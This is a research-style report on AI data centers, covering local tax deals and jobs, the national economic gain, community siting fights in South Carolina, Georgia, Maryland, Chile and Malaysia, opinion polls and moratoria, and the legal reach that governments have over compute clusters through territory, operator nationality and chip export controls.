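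Bahar and Wright estimate that state incentives come to about 2% of investment at the largest campuses. If Sarpy County's incentives were typical, they would be worth about $50 million, or roughly $165,000 per permanent job and twelve times Meta's donations. An extra $5 million a year in tax revenue, equal to 0.2% of the investment, would repay that in ten years. The deal looks expensive as a way to create jobs, but the tax revenue could easily repay it, provided the company would not have built there anyway. The state may also bear the cost by waiving its sales tax while the county collects the property tax.

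Workers appear to gain little beyond the jobs themselves. Brookings finds that data centers create local jobs but fewer than the industry claims, that pay does not rise, and that home prices go up by 2 to 5%. Alvarez and colleagues found a 6% rise in total wages, which is compatible with pay not rising because a county's total can grow when more people work there. Ma concludes from a literature review that the economic benefits are weak or negligible in rural counties, where developers plan to put most new sites.

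How a data center affects residents depends as much on the terms of the deal as on the location. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Ball State University economist Michael Hicks emphasizes "the variability of experience." He thinks residents could end up significantly better off if a data center pays its full property taxes, covers the cost of new power and water infrastructure, and shields nearby homes from noise and emissions. Even then, a county's accounts leave out costs that fall elsewhere, such as air pollution from distant power plants. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate that this pollution causes $4.9 million in damage a year for the average data center opening between 2024 and 2030.

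### The national gain

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate how much the building boom has added to it. He compared 2026 with a version in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was above trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces. But GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage point lower.

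Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad, including about 90% of the money for computers. Buying a foreign-made server adds nothing to American output. The Federal Reserve also responds to a stronger economy by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Including the rise in stock prices that came with the boom brings the gain to about 0.6% of GDP. The model works roughly the same way in reverse, so if the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year.

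Furman's 0.3% of GDP is about $100 billion a year, or roughly $300 for each American. The $29.4 billion that Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centers in PJM's auctions averages about $110 a year for each of the region's 66 million residents, although businesses pay part of it. One figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because Furman's is an increase in what the country produces, while the auction payments mostly move money from customers to plant owners. Much of the increase goes to construction workers, suppliers and shareholders, so a household in Maryland can pay the higher bill without receiving any of the gain.

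Furman's estimate also leaves out AI's effect on productivity, which could eventually matter far more than the construction. Furman sees only small and debatable signs of this effect so far, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, reports the same. It also reports that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips, which buyers of computers and phones may notice. The gain from construction lasts only while companies keep building at this pace, but customers will go on paying for the new lines and power plants for decades.

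## Case records and polls: how communities accept or refuse a site

The terms a county gets from a developer depend partly on what its officials and residents know before the vote, and on whether they can refuse. Researchers can reconstruct who knew what, and when, from agendas, minutes, applications and lawsuits. Most of the detailed records come from places where somebody objected, because a quiet approval attracts few reporters and no lawsuits.

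### Colleton County, South Carolina

On September 8, 2025, the five members of the Colleton County Council (2025) voted for a data center ordinance that had no published text. The agenda listed it "By Title Only", with a one-sentence description. The draft appeared in the packet for the October 6 meeting. It allowed data centers on rural land as a "special exception", which the zoning board may approve case by case if the project meets set conditions. A rural site had to cover at least 300 acres, keep a 150-foot strip of forest around its edge and stay below 65 decibels at its boundary. According to the council's minutes, one resident spoke against the ordinance that evening, noting that it set no maximum size, and the members again passed it unanimously. They scheduled the public hearing and the final vote for the same special meeting on November 10.

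In December, Eagle Rock Partners, a developer from North Carolina, applied under the new rule to put nine buildings on 859 acres of timberland. The campus would draw 1,000 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Landowners sue Colleton County over data center ordinance* (2026). The land lies in the ACE Basin, a largely undeveloped watershed of 1.7 million acres around three rivers. Under the ordinance, the project needed only one vote by the zoning board.

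Many of the residents who met at a church near the site on December 16 had learned of the project only about a week earlier, Mahoney reported in *After a white town rejected a data center*. A pastor whose church stands within sight of the land first heard of it when an environmental activist called. People asked whether their wells would run dry and where their family cemeteries lay in relation to the site's boundary.

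The application did not include enough information to answer the question about wells. *Proposed Data Center Campus in Colleton County* (2025), a letter from the Southern Environmental Law Center to the zoning board, pointed out that the application gave neither the source nor the amount of the campus's water, and that nobody had contacted the nearby city of Walterboro about supplying it. The developer had addressed the zoning conditions on a single page, which promised a 100-foot buffer where the ordinance required 150 feet.

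The letter also greatly overstates the annual water use of a 50 MW data center, putting it at more than 530 million gallons based on 0.32 liters per kWh. That rate gives 140 million liters, or 37 million gallons. The lawyers apparently multiplied by 3.785 instead of dividing to convert liters to gallons. At the full 1,000 MW, the corrected figure would be about 740 million gallons, still more than the 657 million that Walterboro's whole system uses in a year. But the developer proposed a sealed cooling system, which would use far less.

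Nolan (2025) reports in *ACE Basin Data Center Draws Ire at Zoning Appeals Meeting* that hundreds of people came to the zoning board's hearing on December 18. Ken Loeber of Eagle Rock said the finished campus would employ around 450 people and that the company would pay for the grid upgrades it needed. The board had decided beforehand to hear both sides without voting, so Eagle Rock would have to apply again. Nolan (2026) reports in *ACE Basin Data Center Drama* that in January the county council replaced the board's chairman, who opposed the project. That week two residents sued the county, arguing that the ordinance violated state law and the county's own plan for rural land.

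The county settled in October 2026. It agreed to ban data centers across most of its part of the ACE Basin, including the proposed site (Mahoney, *Residents Stopped a Data Center*, 2026). WTMA's *Colleton County settles lawsuit, creating exclusion zone for data centers* (2026) also reports the ban. Three weeks earlier, the council had approved zoning that opens land farther north to data centers (WTMA, *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north*, 2026).

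### Did the developer choose Colleton because of who lives there?

Mahoney's articles present the case as part of a pattern. They report that a majority-white county in Georgia blocked Eagle Rock's project, and that the company then proposed a similar one in Colleton, where the share of Black residents is nearly twice as high. Mahoney does not name the Georgia county, but Nolan identifies it as Jones County. The dates of events there complicate Mahoney's account.

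| 2025 | Colleton County | Eagle Rock in Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Council's first vote on the data center ordinance | |
| September 18 | | Twiggs County approves a 900 MW project |
| September 25 | | Company applies to rezone 634 acres in Jones County |
| October 6 | Council's second vote | |
| October 20 | | Company has withdrawn in Jones County before the vote due that evening |
| November 10 | Hearing and final vote on the agenda | |
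| December | Company's application becomes public | |

41NBC's *Opposition to proposed Jones County data center continues to grow* reported organized opposition to the Jones County application. County officials never voted on the application. Eagle Rock withdrew without giving a reason, according to *Jones County data center halted after developers withdraw* (Warnke, 2025). Colleton's council had taken up its ordinance 17 days before the company applied in Jones County and six weeks before it withdrew. Either the company was already looking at several places at once, or Colleton's officials were writing rules for data centers in general and Eagle Rock took advantage of them.

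The documents show that Eagle Rock left a whiter county amid opposition and soon applied in a county with a larger Black population. They do not show that it picked Colleton because of its residents' race or because it expected less resistance there. Other possible reasons include a large tract of timberland and a gas plant that two utilities plan to build in the county. Private papers could answer part of the question. If Eagle Rock had secured an option on the Colleton land before October 20, the site was not a replacement for Jones County. If it began looking only afterward, Mahoney's account would be much stronger, though that would still not show a racial motive.

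Sources disagree on Colleton County's racial makeup. An earlier article by Capital B, the newsroom that published Mahoney's reports, calls the county majority-Black, but according to the Center for Health Journalism, 41% of its residents are Black or Latino. The people living closest to the site may well be mostly Black, since several Black churches nearby organized the opposition, but a county average can't confirm that.

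The evidence for the complaint about procedure is stronger, because the council's agendas and minutes show that it voted without a text and held a late hearing.

### Code names, nondisclosure agreements and tax deals

Local officials often know about a project long before residents do. A company may ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which bars them from revealing its name or plans. Companies have a legitimate reason to want one, because landowners raise their prices when they learn that a rich buyer needs their land. Officials may sign because they fear the company will otherwise go elsewhere. Residents then cannot prepare questions and may not know the project exists.

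Agendas from such places list projects under code names. In September, the Colleton County Council discussed five of these projects in closed session, including Project Quail and Project Triple Play. A code name does not prove that officials signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the agendas do not show which name, if any, referred to the data center. Ordinary businesses get code names too. In October, the council took a first vote on a tax agreement with "a Company known to the County as Project Quail", and another resolution in the same packet linked that name to QMP, Inc., a firm receiving a grant for building improvements.

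In nearby Newberry County, the public had even less time to react. Officials first announced at the April 2026 meeting, just before they opened the hearing, that "Project Altair" involved a data center, according to the county's website. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) includes a list of warning signs from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, for officials who suspect that an application is really for a data center. The signs include vague descriptions such as "technology park", an applicant that is a newly named shell company, and unusually high demand for power and water.

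Governments may also settle the tax terms before anyone holds a hearing on a site. Georgia passed a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2018 after lobbying by the developer Switch, which then built a campus west of Atlanta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. Residents at a later county hearing could object to the building but had no say over the exemption. Counties can add their own discounts, and in South Carolina they can let a company pay a negotiated fee instead of normal property tax. Colleton County held its hearing on one such deal, with a construction firm, on the night of the final vote, and nobody commented.

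### Who can say no

In August 2025, commissioners in Monroe County, Georgia, unanimously refused to rezone 900 acres for a data center, despite the promise of millions of dollars a year (Blankenship, 2025). A month later, nearby Twiggs County approved Eagle Rock's 900 MW project, a few weeks after the plans became public. Twiggs, with about 7,700 residents, is one of Georgia's least populous counties.

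The county's commissioners had very little information about the project. The rezoning form asked whether it would have an ecological or pollution impact, and the developer answered only "No", according to DeSmog's *Developers Push Huge Server Farm in Another Rural Georgia County* (2025). Georgia normally puts large projects through a regional review, which requires a traffic study and figures for water and power, but the state had paused these reviews for data centers in July. Residents asked the county to wait. Loeber told the commissioners that waiting "would kill" the project, as Rocha (2026) reported in *Data center 'gold rush'*.

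The developer offered a guaranteed $175 million in property tax and two payments of $100,000, and officials read the terms aloud at the meeting where they voted. They also added a ban on cryptocurrency mining, because a resident had noticed that the application would allow it. Residents have sued to overturn the approval. The county denies that it rushed and that the plaintiffs have a substantial interest in the decision. Two months after the vote, a state panel made regional review mandatory for data centers.

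Some counties want to refuse a site but lack the legal power. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, tried twice to pass a moratorium and failed after a state lawmaker warned that they were exceeding their authority. Developers have sued the county twice, after commissioners rejected one project's concept plan because it lacked important information. Residents were well organized and packed the meetings, but their county could not do what Monroe County did.

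Local governments have little say over data centers on federal land. The Trump administration chose the Savannah River Site, a former nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina, as one of four flagship locations for AI data centers and energy projects. County zoning does not generally bind the federal government on its own land, so neighbors depend on federal environmental review, state pollution permits and the courts. Tom Clements, who has monitored nuclear policy in the state for decades, told Mahoney that such projects distract from cleaning up the radioactive waste there. A reasonable argument for the choice is that the site covers about 310 square miles and is already industrial, so a data center in the middle of it would have no close neighbors, although its power plants and water use could still affect people outside the site.

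### Prince George's County, Maryland

Officials in Prince George's County, next to Washington, D.C., set up a task force on data centers after a developer proposed one on the site of the vacant Landover Mall. The planning department already had a site plan dated 2023. The task force assessed the effects of data centers and recommended next steps. In March 2026, *The People's Report* (2026), which the NAACP wrote with a Maryland research center on environmental justice, responded with a list of what the NAACP considered missing.

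The reply argues that the task force did not adequately cover environmental justice, air quality, energy costs or water, and that the county should correct "past missteps" in consulting residents. Landover is 67% Black and 22% Hispanic, and 18% of residents live below the poverty line. The federal Environmental Justice Index scores the area 0.86 out of 1, in the most burdened category. Highways and traffic to a football stadium already pollute its air. A Maryland index gives a still higher score, but the research center that built it also helped write the reply.

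These scores describe Landover before any data center opens. They are a good reason to examine a new source of pollution more closely, but they do not measure how much the project would add. The reply's argument about water is weaker. The site would draw on a utility that serves about 1.9 million people, so it would use a much smaller share of the water supply than an AI campus in a small town. The NAACP is right that extra demand could still be a problem if drought restricts the two rivers that feed the system.

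Prince George's is a useful comparison with Colleton because it is both majority-Black and affluent. Many of its residents are college-educated federal workers, and they obtained a countywide study and wrote a detailed reply to it. Race alone is therefore a poor measure of a community's ability to organize. But Landover, where the site is proposed, is one of the county's poorer areas, so the county's wealth does not automatically protect it.

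### Cerrillos and Johor

Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, got Google to change the design of a data center by challenging its permit. The project won environmental approval in 2020 and could pump up to 169 liters of groundwater a second for cooling. That is 3.9 million gallons a day, as much as the largest American facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's data withdraws. Residents found the figure in the company's public environmental filing. In February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval because the review had not accounted for climate change's effect on the aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

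The court required a better review but did not forbid the data center, and the company responded with a different cooling system. The residents could make their case because the filing stated how much water the site would take, which the Colleton application left out. People who live near the power plants that supply the extra electricity for air cooling had no part in the lawsuit.

The Malaysian state of Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet data center applications before construction, and said later that year that it had rejected nearly 30% of them. In late 2025 a state official announced that Johor would stop approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers because they used too much water. The tiers are an industry rating of how well a site keeps running when equipment fails, and do not measure water use. A developer could meet the rule with a highly reliable site that evaporates just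 as much water. A limit on liters of water used per kWh, or on water demand on the hottest day, would address the problem directly.

Johor's committee can stop a bad design sooner than a court can. In Cerrillos, four years passed between the approval and the court's ruling. But if a committee doesn't publish its reasons, residents can't tell whether it rejected a project for its water use, its power demand or something else.

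### What the polls measured

American opinion has quickly turned against local data centers. Heatmap Pro, the research arm of a climate news outlet, has repeated a poll on them through Embold Research. Futurism reports that opposition rose from 42% in September 2025 to 51% in February 2026. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports 71% by early summer, and the figure was 75% in mid-August. Common Dreams describes the 75% as a share of Americans, but TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that the sample was 2,045 registered voters.

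Other pollsters found the same direction with different levels. The table shows the share who opposed a data center in their local area.

| Poll | Respondents | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2,045 registered voters (latest) | 42% (September 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Change Research | Voters | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg | 1,320 adult citizens (latest) | 49% (ending March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
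| Gallup | National survey | Not asked before | 71% (March 2026) |
| University of Virginia | About 3,200 adults | | 65% |

Over 13 months, Change Research (2026) found a larger rise in opposition than Heatmap Pro did, so the trend does not depend on one firm's methods. The level of opposition is less certain. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed in Gallup's March 2026 survey, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports 49% in a survey that ended the same month. The answer choices may explain part of the gap. Gallup's published question asked whether people would strongly or somewhat favor or oppose "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" and offered no middle position. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, 65% were opposed and fewer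 than 20% in favor, so more than 15% chose neither.

Small changes in wording matter less. Caltech researchers varied how they described a data center's electricity use to different groups, for instance by comparing it with that of 100,000 homes or an aluminum smelter. Opposition stayed above 60% throughout, even though more than a quarter of respondents were unsure. Change Research tested questions with and without the word "AI" and found little difference at the local level. Distance and party may matter more. In a July Politico poll about development within three miles of home, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Donald Trump's were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

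Embold's chief executive attributes the shift mostly to energy costs. The polls do not show how people would vote on a real proposal with a stated tax payment, and these national samples are too small to describe the few thousand people around any one site.

### Pauses on new permits

On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order that pauses permits for data centers drawing 50 MW or more. That threshold exempts many ordinary data centers but would cover any frontier cluster. The pause can last up to one year while the state writes rules to protect ratepayers, the grid and the environment. Jackson and Bernard list 17 guides that officials could use during such a pause, from model zoning codes to advice on negotiating benefits for residents.

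Local pauses have spread faster. In South Carolina, 13 of the 46 counties have enacted one since January, six of them in September alone (OToole, *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*, 2026). Environmental groups welcomed a six-month pause in Clarendon County but said it had a loophole (The Sumter Item, *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon*, 2026). A hastily passed rule can also fail on legal grounds. In September 2025, Jones County, Georgia, limited where data centers could go, but it repealed the limits seven weeks later over doubts that it had passed them legally (GPB, *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers*, 2025).

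A moratorium delays a decision without determining the outcome. Coweta County, south of Atlanta, paused applications, rewrote its zoning code and, after 15 months of debate, approved a $17 billion campus by the narrowest possible margin, according to AJC's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026). Developers were in contact with the county while it wrote the new rules. Prologis, the company behind the campus, called its involvement customary, and the county administrator denied that officials had ever met developers to discuss the ordinance, according to DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* (2026). In November 2026, commissioners in Effingham County, Georgia, approved the site plan for an OpenAI data center and postponed a moratorium vote until January, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI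 Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026).

### Do refusals push data centers onto weaker communities?

Critics such as Paul Black, the activist who alerted the Colleton pastor, argue that when a well-organized community refuses a data center, the developer takes it to one less able to resist. This can happen even if the developer ignores residents' wealth, race and organization. Suppose that, of ten counties, only the three most able to resist refuse data centers, and a developer that is turned away picks another county at random. If it picks another of the three, that county also refuses and the developer moves on, so every project ends up in one of the seven weaker counties.

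A move from a richer place to a poorer one is therefore weak evidence of targeting, because chance would usually produce it. But the result for the poorer place is the same whether or not the developer targeted it. Evidence of a developer's motives matters in a discrimination lawsuit, but a state can use the pattern alone to decide how much notice and information to require.

Eagle Rock's three applications support only part of the argument. It won only in Twiggs County, which had very few residents and voted within weeks of learning of the plan. That fits the claim that projects succeed where communities are least prepared. But Twiggs approved its project a week before Eagle Rock applied in Jones County, so a refusal in Jones could not have pushed the project to Twiggs. Colleton then stopped a project, even though the county is poorer and less white than the places critics mean by strong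 communities.

Colleton's residents had unusual help. A regional law center that didn't depend on the county's resources represented them, ten other groups signed its letter to the zoning board, and a state senator spoke at the hearing. The ACE Basin already contained more than 300,000 acres of protected land, which gave statewide groups a reason to care. People in the north of the county, where the council has now opened land to data centers, may not attract the same support. If a developer applies there, the case will test whether opposition in one part of a county pushes data centers to another.

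The settlement also left in place two utilities' plan for a 2,200 MW gas plant in Colleton. One of the utilities expects data centers to account for nearly 70% of its growth in demand. According to the council's August 2025 minutes, members had already consented to the plant and agreed to send letters of support, before the public information meeting on its pipeline in October. Colleton could therefore get the plant's exhaust while other counties collect taxes from the data centers it powers.

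Van Brimmer (2026) reports in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* that twelve projects, six of them very large, are planned along the Savannah River, far from the Atlanta suburbs where Georgia's earlier data centers clustered. Opposition near Atlanta may explain the shift, but so may cheaper land or a better chance of getting power.

A proper test would start from a complete list of applications, including those that developers withdrew before a vote. Researchers would record each refusal and the developer's next application, then compare the new community with others that also met the project's land and power needs. They would also need the dates on which developers first secured each site, to distinguish developers who moved to another county after a refusal from those who had been searching in several counties from the beginning.

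Builders reply that host communities often want the revenue, and many local officials do. Clint Mueller of Georgia's association of county commissioners told Rocha that officials see data centers as a "cash cow" that lets them lower other residents' taxes, and that they fear the chance will soon pass. Elected officials are entitled to approve a site for its revenue, and residents who would welcome a lower tax bill may not come to a hearing. But most Americans oppose a data center in their area, so a commission's vote is poor evidence that the residents agree.

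The reply is most convincing where officials had time, information and the power to refuse. Coweta County debated its project for 15 months and could have turned it down. Twiggs County had a few weeks and a form with a one-word answer to the question about pollution. Both counties voted yes, so a count of willing hosts would treat them as equal.

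## Legal analysis and operator registers: which governments can control a cluster

A county vote can decide whether a data center opens, but not which AI models the operator trains there. Some researchers think a national government can use the clusters on its soil to regulate AI itself. Data and code are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that inspectors can find. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) gives the example of a host state that requires an audit of a developer's algorithms and training data before a training run may begin.

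The idea matters most to countries with few other means of regulating AI. The United States has legal power over most leading developers because they are American companies, and the European Union can set conditions for selling in its large market. A smaller country has neither advantage but may have a cluster. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe audits before training as a possibility and name no state that requires them. The closest rule they mention is Norway's, which requires data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

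### Laws that follow the place, the company or the chip

Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its territory or conduct that has substantial effects there. A Malaysian rule therefore binds every data center in Malaysia, whoever owns it. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so an American rule can bind an American cloud company's site near Kuala Lumpur. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a legal basis for a government to exercise authority it would otherwise lack.

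The best-known law of this kind is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It lets American investigators with a warrant make an American company hand over data it holds anywhere in the world. According to *Sovereign Compute*, in the newsletter ciphertalk, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be protected from the American authorities. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach over Chinese companies.

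The CLOUD Act is narrower than often assumed. It covers stored data sought in criminal investigations, so a prosecutor could perhaps use it to obtain a file of model weights but not to stop a training run. If the customer is a foreigner living abroad, the company can ask a court to cancel a demand when complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement under the act. Only a few countries, including the United Kingdom and Australia, have one.

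Export controls apply to the chips themselves. The United States requires a license to send certain advanced chips to certain destinations, and the requirement can also cover later sales between foreign countries or between companies within one country. It extends to chips made abroad with American technology, including those Nvidia orders from Taiwan.

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in a third country. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's export control agency closed much of this gap in its controls with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators that already provide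 such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face future restrictions.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 16,000. Roughly 750 H100s would reach the threshold, and at the density of Colossus 2 they would need less than 1 MW. The rule adds up computing across linked data centers, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected sites.

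Suppliers also need a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports. An American company can therefore equip a Malaysian data center with Nvidia chips more easily than a Malaysian company can.

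### A legal claim and actual control

A government can have a strong legal claim over a cluster but little control of it, or the reverse. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim authority over the same site, and that the outcome depends on each government's power to enforce its claim, whether the company cooperates, and any international agreements.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone late that day, as Fortune reported. The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains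 that the department had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. A customer sued, but Anthropic had already complied, and the department ended the directive on June 30. The order applied regardless of where the data centers running the models were located.

The November rule avoids part of this legal problem by putting a condition on sending the chip to the data center, rather than treating renting the chip as an export. A later change of use can also require a license.

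Malaysia, by contrast, has undisputed authority over data centers on its own land but doesn't know who uses the chips inside them. In December, the trade minister asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, saying that officials lacked proper records of their own, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). A month earlier, the government said it was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips.

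A host government that checks only who owns a data center can miss the company operating the chips and the customer using them. At one site in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

### Counting cloud regions: Compute North, South and Desert

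Three studies have tried to measure which governments could make such claims. Lehdonvirta and colleagues began with territory. In October 2023, they listed every cloud region (a group of connected data centers that customers can choose by location) belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. They then recorded which regions offered Nvidia's H100 (2023), A100 (2020) and much weaker V100 (2017) chips.

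Thirty countries had a region with at least one of these chips. Besides the United States and China, 15 had A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call these the "Compute North" and think these countries could set conditions for developing AI. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which are more useful for running finished models. They could control what runs locally but have less influence over development. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", with no public cloud AI computing. This group includes every lower-income country and some rich ones.

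The map doesn't show how many chips each country has, because it treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. China had more regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but the United States had eight of the nine regions with H100s, and the other was in the Netherlands. The ten experts the researchers interviewed generally expected American regions to have more of each chip than regions elsewhere, so better data would probably widen the American lead.

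The census also left out Google's TPU chips and all private clusters, so Colossus 2 and Meta's campuses would not appear on a map based on it. Its categories have aged quickly too. Malaysia was in the Compute South with a single region of V100s, but Johor has since become one of the world's fastest-growing data center markets. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out the nationality of the cloud companies.

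### Territory, operator and chip maker

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the same three researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examine nationality at three levels: how much AI computing is located on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. They add three European providers to the earlier six, and the nine cover about 70% of the world market.

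Of 225 cloud regions counted, 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, with 27 in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Twenty-four countries had chips suitable for training. About one country in six therefore has some AI computing on its territory.

The number falls sharply at the operator level, where only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centers on their own soil operated by domestic companies. But the sample partly determines this result. All nine providers are American, Chinese or European, so no other country could have qualified, even if a local company ran a large cluster there. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter to their home markets. The finding is good evidence that companies from a few countries dominate the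 public cloud, but it does not show that India or Japan has no domestic operators.

Most AI chips come from Nvidia, and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them. American and Chinese cloud companies are also designing their own. A European country can therefore have a cluster on its territory, run by a European company, and still depend on an American supplier for every upgrade.

### The operators of 775 projects

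Richardson and colleagues tried to cover more than the big cloud providers. In 2024, they asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or national clouds. They checked the results by hand and recorded the companies involved. Their register lists 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a total reported investment of $360 billion.

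A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. Few projects publish their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, inside and outside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
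| Domestic, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five projects but almost half by value, so the average American-run project has about four times the reported investment of the average project run by others. If the proxy is sound, a government that only counts foreign-run sites will underestimate how much of its computing the US government can control.

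The register's biggest gap is the 53% of projects with no identified operator. These projects account for 36% of investment, so the true American share of the register's value could be from 48%, if none of their operators is American, to 84%, if all are. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is 75%. Some of the projects with no identified operator were still being planned, and their operators may not have been chosen or announced.

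Richardson and colleagues also say that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment. This appears slightly too high, because it adds the 48% under American companies to the 5% under Chinese ones, and most of the Chinese share is inside China, where those companies are domestic. Chinese operators outside China account for only 1%, so the foreign share is about 49% and the domestic share about 15%.

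Investment is an imperfect proxy for computing because a dollar buys more where labor is cheap or the buyer gets a bulk discount, and many projects reported no investment. Asking about "sovereign" projects probably favored those that governments had publicized. Chinese projects are underrepresented because little public information exists about them. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the largest current projects.

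From these figures, Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing the United States could claim authority over. They start with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Using the 56% share for AI projects gives 80%. This calculation mixes two populations, because Synergy's figure covers the data centers of large internet companies, while the register also includes supercomputers and government clouds. A rough check uses Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 70% of AI computing and China 15%. If American companies run half of the rest, the total is about 78%. In both calculations, most of the reach comes from territory, and the operators' nationality adds 26 percentage points in the first and 8 in the second.

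These percentages measure possible legal claims. They do not measure how often a government could enforce one, which depends on the particular site.

### A cluster in Malaysia with an American operator

If an American cloud company runs a 300 MW cluster of Nvidia chips in Johor and rents part of it to a French company, three governments have some authority over the cluster.

| Government | What it can order | What it can block | What it can seize | How quickly |
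|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, including Johor state | Inspections, and records where its law requires them | Power, water, permits and equipment imports | The building, chips and disks | Hours to cut grid power or send police, weeks for a permit dispute, months or longer for a new law |
| United States | The operator to hand over data, drop a customer or switch off access | Shipments of new chips and parts | The operator's money and property in the United States, but nothing in Johor without Malaysia's help | The same day for a letter like the one to Anthropic, days or weeks for a warrant, months or years before a lack of new chips matters |
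| France | The customer to stop using the cluster or hand over its records | The customer's transfers of personal data to Malaysia | The customer's property in France | Days to months |

These times are rough estimates, except for the same-day letter. They suggest that Malaysia can do the most damage to the cluster, while the United States has more precise control over what it does.

If Malaysia cut the power, backup generators would keep some or all of the chips running until the fuel ran out or police entered the site. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so if a recent copy were stored abroad, the company could continue the run in another country after the cluster stopped.

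Seizure would also gain Malaysia less than the price of the chips suggests. The operator could cancel passwords and encryption keys from abroad before officials reached the racks, and the state would then have machines it could not easily use and files it could not read. The United States could also forbid American companies to supply repairs or software. Malaysia might eventually get the chips running, but it would lose the operator's taxes and probably deter the next investor.

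Washington could order the operator to drop one customer without changing service for anyone else, and Malaysian officials might not find out. If Malaysia ordered the operator to keep serving that customer, the operator would have to break one country's law. It would most likely obey the United States, where it has its executives, most of its assets and its supply of chips.

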